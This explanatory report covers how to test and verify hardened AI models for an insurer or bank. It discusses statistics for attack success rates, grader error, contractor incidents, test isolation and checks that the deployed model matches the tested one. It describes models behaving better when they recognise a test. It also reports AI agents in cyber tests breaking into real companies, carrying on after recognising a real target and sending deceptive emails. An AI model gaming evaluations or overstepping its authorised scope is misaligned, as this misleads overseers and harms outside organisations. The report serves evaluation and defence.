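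This could distort any safety score. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $f_r$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_u$ its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is

$$F = a f_r + (1-a) f_u.$$

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise fails 16% of the time. If it recognises 20% of tests before hardening and 90% afterwards, its failure rate in testing drops from 12.8% to 1.6%. The vendor could truthfully report an eightfold improvement, but if the model takes every customer's request as genuine, it still fails 16% of the time in use. This can happen without any cheating, because a model trained in thousands of simulated offices may simply learn to recognise them.

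Testers in 2026 can partly check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. They can search its reasoning traces for remarks about being tested and compare failure rates between runs with and without such remarks, although the traces are incomplete. With deeper access, they can edit the reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo did. With the weights, they can try to suppress the internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test, as Anthropic has done with its own models.

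The insurer can also make its test harder to recognise by mixing attacks into copies of ordinary claims, at roughly the rate it expects attacks in practice. If the hardened model then fails much more often than it did in the vendor's simulation, or mentions tests more often than the original model does, the insurer should put less weight on the vendor's score.

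## Working out what the numbers show

Suppose the insurer's tester reproduces the vendor's counts, with the original model failing on 135 of 300 attack prompts and the hardened model on 12. The hardened model's 4% failure rate is an estimate, and how far the insurer can trust it depends on the number of prompts, how much they resemble each other, how often the grader makes mistakes and how many versions the vendor tried.

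### Margin of error

Another 300 prompts of the same kind might have produced 8 failures, or 17. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. This measures how much a rate varies by chance from one set of prompts to the next:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{300}}\approx1.1\text{ percentage points},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ the number of prompts. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of 1.8% to 6.2%. This shortcut works badly when failures are rare. If the model never failed, the standard error would be zero, as if 300 prompts had proved it perfect.

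The Wilson interval avoids that problem. It contains every true rate $p$ that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 12 failures in 300 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true failure rate about 95% of the time, as long as the prompts are independent and the grader is right.

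For zero failures there is an even simpler calculation. A model with a true failure rate $p$ passes all 300 prompts with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. A perfect score on 300 prompts therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.)

These intervals describe attacks similar to the 300. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, but the insurer needs it because fraudsters won't limit themselves to the tester's prompts.

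Chance can't explain the improvement, so the vendor clearly changed something. Assuming the two results are independent, the 41-point reduction has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the "91% fewer successful attacks" could be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

Choosing between two hardened models is harder. Suppose a rival product fails on 20 of the same 300 prompts, compared with 12 for the first product. Chance could easily produce that difference in totals. But if the rival failed on the same 12 prompts and on 8 others, all 8 disagreements favour the first product. If the two were equally good, a split that one-sided would be as unlikely as getting the same side on eight coin tosses in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance. Miller recommends this prompt-by-prompt comparison, which requires no extra testing. The insurer can do it only if both vendors supply results for each prompt.

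### Prompts that resemble each other

Testers often write a few attack templates and vary the names, amounts and wording. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 30 templates with 10 prompts each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0 the prompts in a template would be unrelated, and at 1 they would always succeed or fail together.) The effective sample size, meaning the number of unrelated prompts that would give the same precision, is then

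$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{300}{1+9\times0.5}\approx55,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ the correlation. Putting 55 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 1% to 13%.

Writing more variations of the same templates hardly helps, because with 30 templates and this correlation, the effective sample can never exceed 60, even with a million prompts. To raise that limit, the tester needs more templates.

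Miller found a similar problem in three published tests that group related questions. Standard errors that accounted for the grouping were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the usual ones. In the insurer's example, the factor is about 2.3.

Running each prompt ten times also creates groups. It gives a better estimate of how the model responds to those 300 prompts, but the 3,000 answers don't count as 3,000 separate attacks. Repeat runs are still worth doing because scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026) points out. That paper presents free software that uses decades-old methods to handle grouped prompts and paired comparisons. Another option is to resample whole groups at random many times and measure how much the score varies, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*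 (2026) does with rewordings of the same question.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.04)^{50}\approx87\%.$$

But an average of 4% can arise in different ways. If every prompt works 4% of the time, the 87% is right. Alternatively, 12 prompts might always work and the other 288 never. In that case, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 50 times would have only a 4% chance of succeeding. One who tries 50 different prompts would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then reuse it on every claim.

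In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some attacks or targets were evidently much harder than others. Attackers who learn from each failure can push the rate above what independence would predict.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how an average can hide changes in individual prompts' chances of success. They ran 100 harmful prompts, varying how random the model's answers were. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest settings, while the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. They liken comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate to a drug trial that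 compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

The tester should also report the failure rate for the worst template. If nine of the 12 failures came from 10 attempts with one template, that template's failure rate is 90%, and an attacker who finds it has no reason to use the others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk, and asks evaluators to state how they combined repeated attempts.

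### When the grader makes mistakes

Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the grader catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly counts as failures. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the grader will on average record a rate of

$$r=t\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

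$$\theta=\frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose the insurer's grader misses 40% of real failures and raises no false alarms, so $t=0.6$ and $f=0$. Then the recorded 4% corresponds to a true rate of $0.04/0.6\approx6.7\%$, or 20 failures instead of 12.

False alarms also matter a lot when most answers are safe. If the same grader also wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, about half of its 12 recorded failures would be false alarms, and the corrected rate would be 3.4%. The tester needs both error rates to tell whether 4% is too low or too high.

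To estimate them, people have to label a sample of answers, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the margin of error. For a failure rate, their formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, becomes

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_1}}{(t-f)^2},$$

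where people labelled $m_0$ safe answers and $m_1$ real failures. The three terms on top are the chance variation in the test, in the false-alarm rate and in the catch rate. Dividing by $(t-f)^2$ magnifies all of them when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as $t-f$ approaches zero.

Suppose people label 50 real failures and 200 safe answers, and the grader caught 30 of the failures and flagged none of the safe answers. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the insurer's interval becomes about 2.6% to 12%, compared with 2.3% to 6.9% for a perfect grader.

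A buyer may only want to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the rate the grader would record if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for chance. If the true rate were 10%, the insurer's grader would record 6%. With the margin subtracted, the tester can certify "below 10%" only if the grader records at most 10 failures in 300. With 12, the model doesn't pass. With a perfect grader, the model could pass with up to 21 recorded failures.

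For a test this small, people could read all 300 answers in 15 hours, at three minutes each. The correction is more useful for the thousands of attempts in an adaptive test.

The correction also doesn't help when a grader finds nothing, because correcting a recorded rate of zero gives zero or less, whatever the grader's catch rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked conversations with transaction agents. In one batch, the model reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

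### A grader may treat the two models differently

The correction works only if $t$ and $f$ describe the answers under test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise a safety grader's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A grader that misses 10% of failures in one style and 34% in another would record a true failure rate of 6% as 5.4% in the first style and about 4% in the second. Because hardening often changes a model's style, the tester should estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model. This is difficult for a well-hardened model, which produces few real failures to label.

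Graders can also make a model look less safe than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels of attacked models' answers, and found the graders only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The result is still a reason for caution about attacks that make many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and the tester counts any flag in 50 attempts as a success, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail 39% of the time.

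*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, reports a human check of 500 graded answers. The grader had raised 43 false alarms, marking safe answers as failures, and missed 3 real failures. The paper argues that its method is, if anything, better than its figures suggest. That follows for the absolute reduction in failures if the grader's error rates are the same with and without the defence. If the defence also removes whatever triggers the false alarms, part of the measured improvement comes from fewer false alarms rather than fewer failures.

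The choice of grader can matter more than the number of prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. The usual standard errors leave out the overall differences, and adding prompts doesn't reduce them. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading instructions cut the projected standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. If all three graders make the same mistake, comparing their grades won't reveal it, so the tester also needs some human labels.

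### Picking the best version

The luck that flatters a vendor's best-scoring version grows with the number of versions it tries. Suppose it tests 20, each with a true failure rate of 8%, on 300 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best result will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

$$8\%-1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{300}}\approx5\%.$$

The 1.87 is the average distance of the lowest of 20 random draws from the middle of a bell curve.

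A margin of error doesn't correct for this. An ordinary 95% interval should fall entirely below the true rate about once in 40 tests, but when the vendor reports only the best of 20 versions, that happens more than a quarter of the time.

The effect is smaller if all 20 versions face the same prompts, because an easy set makes every version look better by a similar amount. If the versions' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best score will average about 6%.

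*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark, although the cases it cites concern general ability, not safety. Trying many versions is a sensible way to develop a product, but the vendor then has to choose one and test it on new prompts, so that luck on the earlier prompts doesn't inflate the result.

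### Reporting safety and usefulness together

Most jailbreaking studies treat refusal as safety, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, so a program that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

The insurer's tester therefore gives both models 300 ordinary claims as well. Suppose the original refuses 3 and the hardened model refuses 18. The report should put the two rates side by side, with their intervals:

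| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary claims refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% (39–51%) | 1% (0.3–2.9%) |
| Hardened model | 4% (2.3–6.9%) | 6% (3.8–9.3%) |
| Program that refuses everything | 0% | 100% |

The attack rate and the refusal rate must come from the same version of the model at the same settings. Otherwise a vendor could quote the attack rate from a strict setting and the refusal rate from a lenient one.

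Averaging the two columns into one score would hide the trade-off, because attacks are usually much rarer than ordinary claims. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 messages a year, including 10 attacks. Hardening would prevent about four successful attacks and cause about 5,000 extra refusals. If each refusal takes $15 of a clerk's time, the insurer pays about $75,000 a year, or $18,000 for each attack prevented. That expense is justified if a typical attack would drain $200,000 from an account, but not if it would only produce a rude reply.

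### How many prompts support "below 0.1%"?

A vendor that claims a failure rate below 0.1% needs far more than 300 prompts. If the model never fails, the number required for 95% confidence is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)}\approx2{,}995.$$

This calculation reverses the earlier zero-failure one and assumes that the prompts are independent and the grader is perfect. Each later row of the table changes one condition and keeps the others.

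| Condition | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| No failures | about 3,000 |
| One failure | about 4,700 |
| Grader misses 40% of failures | about 5,000 |
| Ten prompts per template, correlation 0.5 | about 16,500 |
| A model that really fails 0.05% of the time should pass at least 80% of the time | about 19,500, with up to 12 failures |

An honest vendor can still fail the test, as the last row shows. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without failing. A vendor that plans too small a test may be tempted to repeat it until the model passes.

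In a test like this, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would record about 30 failures in 3,000 even if every answer were safe, so people would have to read every flagged answer. The test would also need about 1,650 different templates at ten prompts each. Few buyers could afford such a test, but a vendor that claims a failure rate "below 0.1%" should be able to show that it ran one.

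### Attacks nobody tried

All these calculations treat the test prompts as a random sample of the attacks the model will face. Miller states that his formulas assume the questions were drawn at random from an unseen, infinite population. In practice, the tester wrote the test prompts using attacks that people already knew about or could think of.

Suppose a share $w$ of next year's attacks are of a kind that nobody tested, and the model fails on a share $u$ of those. Its overall failure rate will be

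$$(1-w)\times4\%+w\,u.$$

If one attack in ten is new, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on $u$, the rate for new attacks. Testing another 10,000 familiar prompts would make the 4% more precise but would not help estimate $u$. The tester can guess $w$, the share of attacks that are new, from how often new attacks have appeared, and $u$ from how similar models coped with them, but should label the result a judgment and keep it out of the margin of error.

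## Keeping an outsourced test from causing harm

A tester who gives a model working tools has to make sure those tools affect nothing outside the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during tests that the same contractor, Irregular, ran for the four companies.

Irregular, a startup in Tel Aviv, builds simulated company networks and measures how well models can attack them. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model tries to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Developers often switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the underlying model can do. The main protection for outsiders is then the simulation's isolation from real systems.

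### Four disclosures

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had used Irregular's test environment to get into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, which it blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed the problem until Anthropic's search.

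In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its announcement hadn't detected anything.

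Irregular then told its other customers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after news outlets had reported them. Google's Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into two others with login details it found online, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

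| Developer | Organisations entered | How it learned of the problem | Public disclosure | Delay after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | three | its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | about a week |
| OpenAI | one | from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | six days |
| Meta | one | from Irregular, late July | 5 August | about a week |
| Google | three | from Irregular, late July | 18 September | about seven weeks |

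These add up to eight organisations, but the real number is probably lower, because Irregular says that several models attacked the same real domain.

*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose the incidents publicly because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped in each case, but only after entering another company's system. Google told the three companies and the authorities, which matters more to the victims than a public statement. But with a public statement, Google would also have informed Irregular's other customers and the rest of the industry how widespread the problem was.

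Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after one of its researchers resigned over safety. ETV Bharat doesn't say who ran that test, so attributing the incident to Irregular would require better evidence.

A test can also go wrong when models are given internet access on purpose. On 25 July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started an exercise in which models could go online to download tools. The instructions listed the permitted targets but didn't specify what the models could do on the open internet. AISI recorded 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and sent deceptive emails to real software developers. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days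 after the exercise began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The first incident at Irregular took about three months to detect.

### Irregular's account

In August, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the disclosed incidents to one problem in one test scenario. An engineer had chosen a company name without realising that it matched a real domain, and the environment had internet access. Irregular usually checks for such matches. It disabled the test, began reviewing more of the models' actions by hand and promised a white paper on safe testing. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the company had fixed the fault the same day.

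The single scenario doesn't explain all the incidents. Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario, and a shared name explains only one of them. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google didn't comment until the following month.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's post. It gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of the people responsible for the fixes, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. AISI had published its own count, named the models and given the times of detection. Woodward also argued that Irregular gave three incompatible explanations for the shared name: an oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that somebody registers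 a matching domain later. The first two are compatible, because an obscure domain is easy to overlook. The third calls for a different fix, and Irregular didn't say whether it had happened here.

Both supplier management and the models' behaviour contributed to the incidents, although Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that their common cause makes them a problem of managing a supplier rather than one of dangerous models. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, whereas the research model stopped when it realised. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By the end of August it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release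 checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### When several developers rely on one tester

Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of the few specialists in this work, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with it.

Sharing a tester can make accidents less frequent, but each one affects more developers. Suppose any tester has a 5% chance each year of leaving a simulation open to the internet. If four developers use four separate testers, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is $1-0.95^4\approx19\%$. If they share one tester, the chance is only 5%, but the mistake affects all four. With separate testers, the chance that all four are affected in the same year is $0.05^4$, or about 1 in 160,000.

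A shared tester can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about the danger on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. With separate testers, OpenAI might have learned of it only from Anthropic's public post, and would have had to check whether its own tester had made a similar mistake.

The public learned much less. On 7 August a spokesperson for Irregular wouldn't tell Martin whether the problem had affected other customers. Irregular later said it had already informed every affected developer by then, including Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but because it didn't answer, outsiders thought for six more weeks that the problem involved only three developers.

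Speed is another risk. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If several developers want results in the same week, a firm of 35 people has little time to check each environment. The developers set their own release dates, so they are partly responsible for the time pressure Lahav described.

A buyer who orders two outside tests should ask whether both testers use the same environment, because a fault in a shared environment could affect both results.

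### Who answers for the contractor's errors

Meta said the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It listed precautions that both companies had missed, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the test.

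Anthropic's approach makes more sense, because the developer chooses the contractor, supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter about Meta's incident reflects the same view. It notes that Meta blamed Irregular, but still questions Meta's own containment, monitoring and rules for reducing safeguards.

None of this settles who would have to pay for the harm. The organisations whose systems the models broke into never agreed to take part, and the break-ins may have violated computer-misuse or data-protection law. In August, Martin asked the companies about legal action and police inquiries, but none of them answered.

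The law doesn't reliably expose such incidents, either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. It restarted internal evaluations fairly quickly, but outside testing of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks. That testing had resumed by 31 August under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes.

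Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following conditions. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each evaluation. The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond what is allowed. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop the model from doing so.

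Running a test without internet access is a compromise. Irregular and AISI both argue that some tests need controlled access because real attackers can use the internet. A test without it may underestimate what a model can do, but most buyers of a hardened model don't need to know how well it can attack other companies.

Anthropic also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release checks. The model can't solve the exercise without leaving the permitted area, so Anthropic can see whether the model gives up or breaks the rules. OpenAI promised to review how it sets the scope, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests. Google says Irregular changed its procedures.

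### Before a buyer's test begins

A bank's test of a hardened customer-service agent can cause harm even if nobody asks the agent to hack anyone. If somebody leaves the test copy connected to the bank's live systems, an injected instruction could make the agent email real customers or send real money. The buyer can prevent most such accidents before testing starts.

The test should start with a written scope that lists every system, account and tool the agent may use, the actions it may take, and who is responsible for each part of the setup. The bank can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. If the test copy runs on a cloud company's machines or uses an outside email service, those suppliers may also have to agree.

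The agent's instructions should contain the same limits. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. Claude acted as if it were true and treated real companies as part of the exercise. The tester should also make sure each task is possible. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach the intended target.

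Invented companies and customers need addresses that can't belong to anyone. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" and ".example" for this. A model might recognise these endings and behave better than usual, so a tester who wants more realistic names should check before every run that they still don't belong to anyone.

Next, somebody who didn't build the environment, such as the bank's own network staff or a second security firm, should confirm that it is isolated. They try to reach an outside address and the bank's live systems from every machine and tool the agent can use, and sign a dated record of the results. They repeat the check after any change to the setup. The test copy should hold only dummy passwords and payment details, so that any connection the check missed does less damage.

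### Logging and stopping

Checking a sample of the records afterwards isn't enough. Only six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed had reached an outside organisation, and a random check of a tenth of the runs would have had about a 53% chance ($0.9^6$) of missing all six. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample.

Irregular says live monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking test behaves suspiciously all the time. A sealed test allows a much simpler rule, where any outside connection except the one to the model itself sets off an alarm. The tester should trigger that alarm on purpose before starting, since even OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents had weaknesses that METR and Redwood found only by testing it. The logs should go to a system the agent can't change.

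The contract also needs a rule for stopping, such as:

The monitor ends a run when the agent contacts any system outside the written scope. The tester then stops every run in the same environment. Testing resumes only after the bank and the tester have both approved a written explanation and repeated the isolation check.

Somebody with the authority to stop the test must be on call for as long as it runs, including at night. The bank shouldn't rely on the model to stop by itself. It should also pay the tester for any time lost when the test is stopped, so that the tester doesn't hesitate to stop it.

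### Notification, liability and insurance

The tester should tell the bank about any contact with an outside system within 24 hours, even if nobody yet knows whether it did harm. The contract should say which of the two must warn the affected organisation just as quickly. Anthropic took three or four days to give this warning after finding the incidents.

The tester also has to be free to warn other customers who use the same environment. An ordinary confidentiality clause could prevent this, so the contract should let the tester describe the fault without naming the bank. If the test harmed outsiders, the bank and the tester should publish the number, dates and causes of the incidents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that no independent institution would have discovered the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents if the companies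 had kept quiet.

The contract should then settle who pays for what. A sensible starting point is for the tester to pay for faults in the environment it built, and for the bank to pay if it supplied live passwords or the wrong list of systems. But a small tester may want to limit its liability to its fee. If that fee is $60,000 and the tester's mistake costs a stranger $2 million, the limit leaves $1.94 million uncovered. The stranger, who never signed the contract, may be able to sue the bank as well as the tester.

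The bank should ask for proof that the tester has liability insurance, and read the exclusions in both its own policy and the tester's. Some insurers want to limit cover for mistakes by AI agents, and a policy may also exclude deliberate hacking. The bank should ask both insurers to confirm in writing that they cover damage to outsiders when an agent leaves the agreed test environment. If they won't, the bank can remove the riskiest tools from the test or set aside money for a claim.

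## Making sure the tested model is the one in use

Suppose the insurer's hardened model fails on 4% of attacks in a careful test and starts answering customers in March. The 4% applies only to the system the tester examined. By June, customers may be dealing with a different system, and the insurer may not know.

### How a model changes after the test

If another company hosts the model, that company can update it without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses through which 10 companies offer models to customers. Over more than four months, the checks flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI,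 wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A host can also save memory by storing each of the model's weights with fewer bits, or quietly serve a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that do this for only some requests, or that avoid detection by treating benchmark questions differently.

The insurer's own staff might rewrite the standing instructions, switch off a guardrail that blocks too many genuine claims, or fine-tune the model on the company's letters. Any of these changes can undo the hardening, even when it makes business sense.

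Fine-tuning is probably the riskiest change. In 2023 a team from Princeton and other institutions found that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their refusals. Most hardening is fine-tuning, so later training can presumably overwrite it. How much protection the model loses will depend on the model and the data, so the insurer has to measure it.

There is little evidence on how compression affects a model's safety. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from a toxicity benchmark. The model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time with 4-bit weights and 2.6% with 16-bit weights, a difference of about one answer. But the 4-bit model's rate varied from 1.7% to 2.4% across three computer setups, so the test was too small to detect a modest effect. The model also hadn't been specially hardened, so the result doesn't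 show that hardening survives compression.

Swapping the whole model can change a safety score in either direction. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Some endpoints looked safer than the official model, while others had nearly twice its harmfulness score. A bank is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but its tester might. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that had used these services.

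### With the weights in hand

A buyer who has the model's files can use cryptographic hashes to check that they match the ones tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The tester publishes the hashes of the files it tested, and the buyer compares them with hashes computed on the server that answers customers.

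Fine-tuning can produce a small add-on file that the server loads alongside the original weights. The model then behaves differently, even though the weights' hash still matches. The tester should therefore also record hashes for any add-ons, the standing instructions, the guardrail and its settings, and the list of tools.

A hash mismatch shows only that the files changed. Compressing the model or converting it to another format will change the hash even if the answers stay much the same. The simplest solution is to make these changes first and test the exact files that will go into service.

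### With only an interface

A buyer without the files can compare the model's answers with saved ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model, and the same number from the service they were checking. Language models usually vary their answers, so the test compares the overall patterns. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match, and calculates

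$$D=\bar s_{RR}+\bar s_{SS}-2\bar s_{RS},$$

where $\bar s_{RR}$ is the average number of matches between two reference answers, $\bar s_{SS}$ between two answers from the service, and $\bar s_{RS}$ between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, $D$ should be close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be chance, the tester shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates it.

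In simulations, the test typically detected compression or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than $1. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

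Repeating the test catches more changes but raises more false alarms. If one test detects a change 77.4% of the time, three tests with fresh answers would all miss it only about 1% of the time. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in three tests is 14%. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone accuses the host.

For a hardened model, the reference answers should be collected on the day of the test, from the version the tester examined. Some of the prompts should be attacks, because a change could weaken the model's resistance to them without noticeably affecting how it continues an encyclopedia article. The insurer should send the prompts from an ordinary customer account, mixed with normal traffic, so that the host can't easily recognise them.

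Continuous monitoring needs a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that a year of monitoring costs $146 with Gao and colleagues' test and $0.14 with its own method, which requests the probabilities for a single token. Many services don't reveal those probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give two different next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it gives, so the change can be detected from the answers alone. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only answers.

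### Hardware attestation

None of these comparisons helps much if the vendor won't release the weights and the tester won't reveal the attacks. They can instead meet inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software it is running. Schnabl and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data.
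2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a hash of the enclave's software. The vendor and the auditor each check the signature and the hash.
3. The vendor sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation linking it to the hashes of the model and the test.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the log and signs each answer.

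The last step is to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. This check can cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions.

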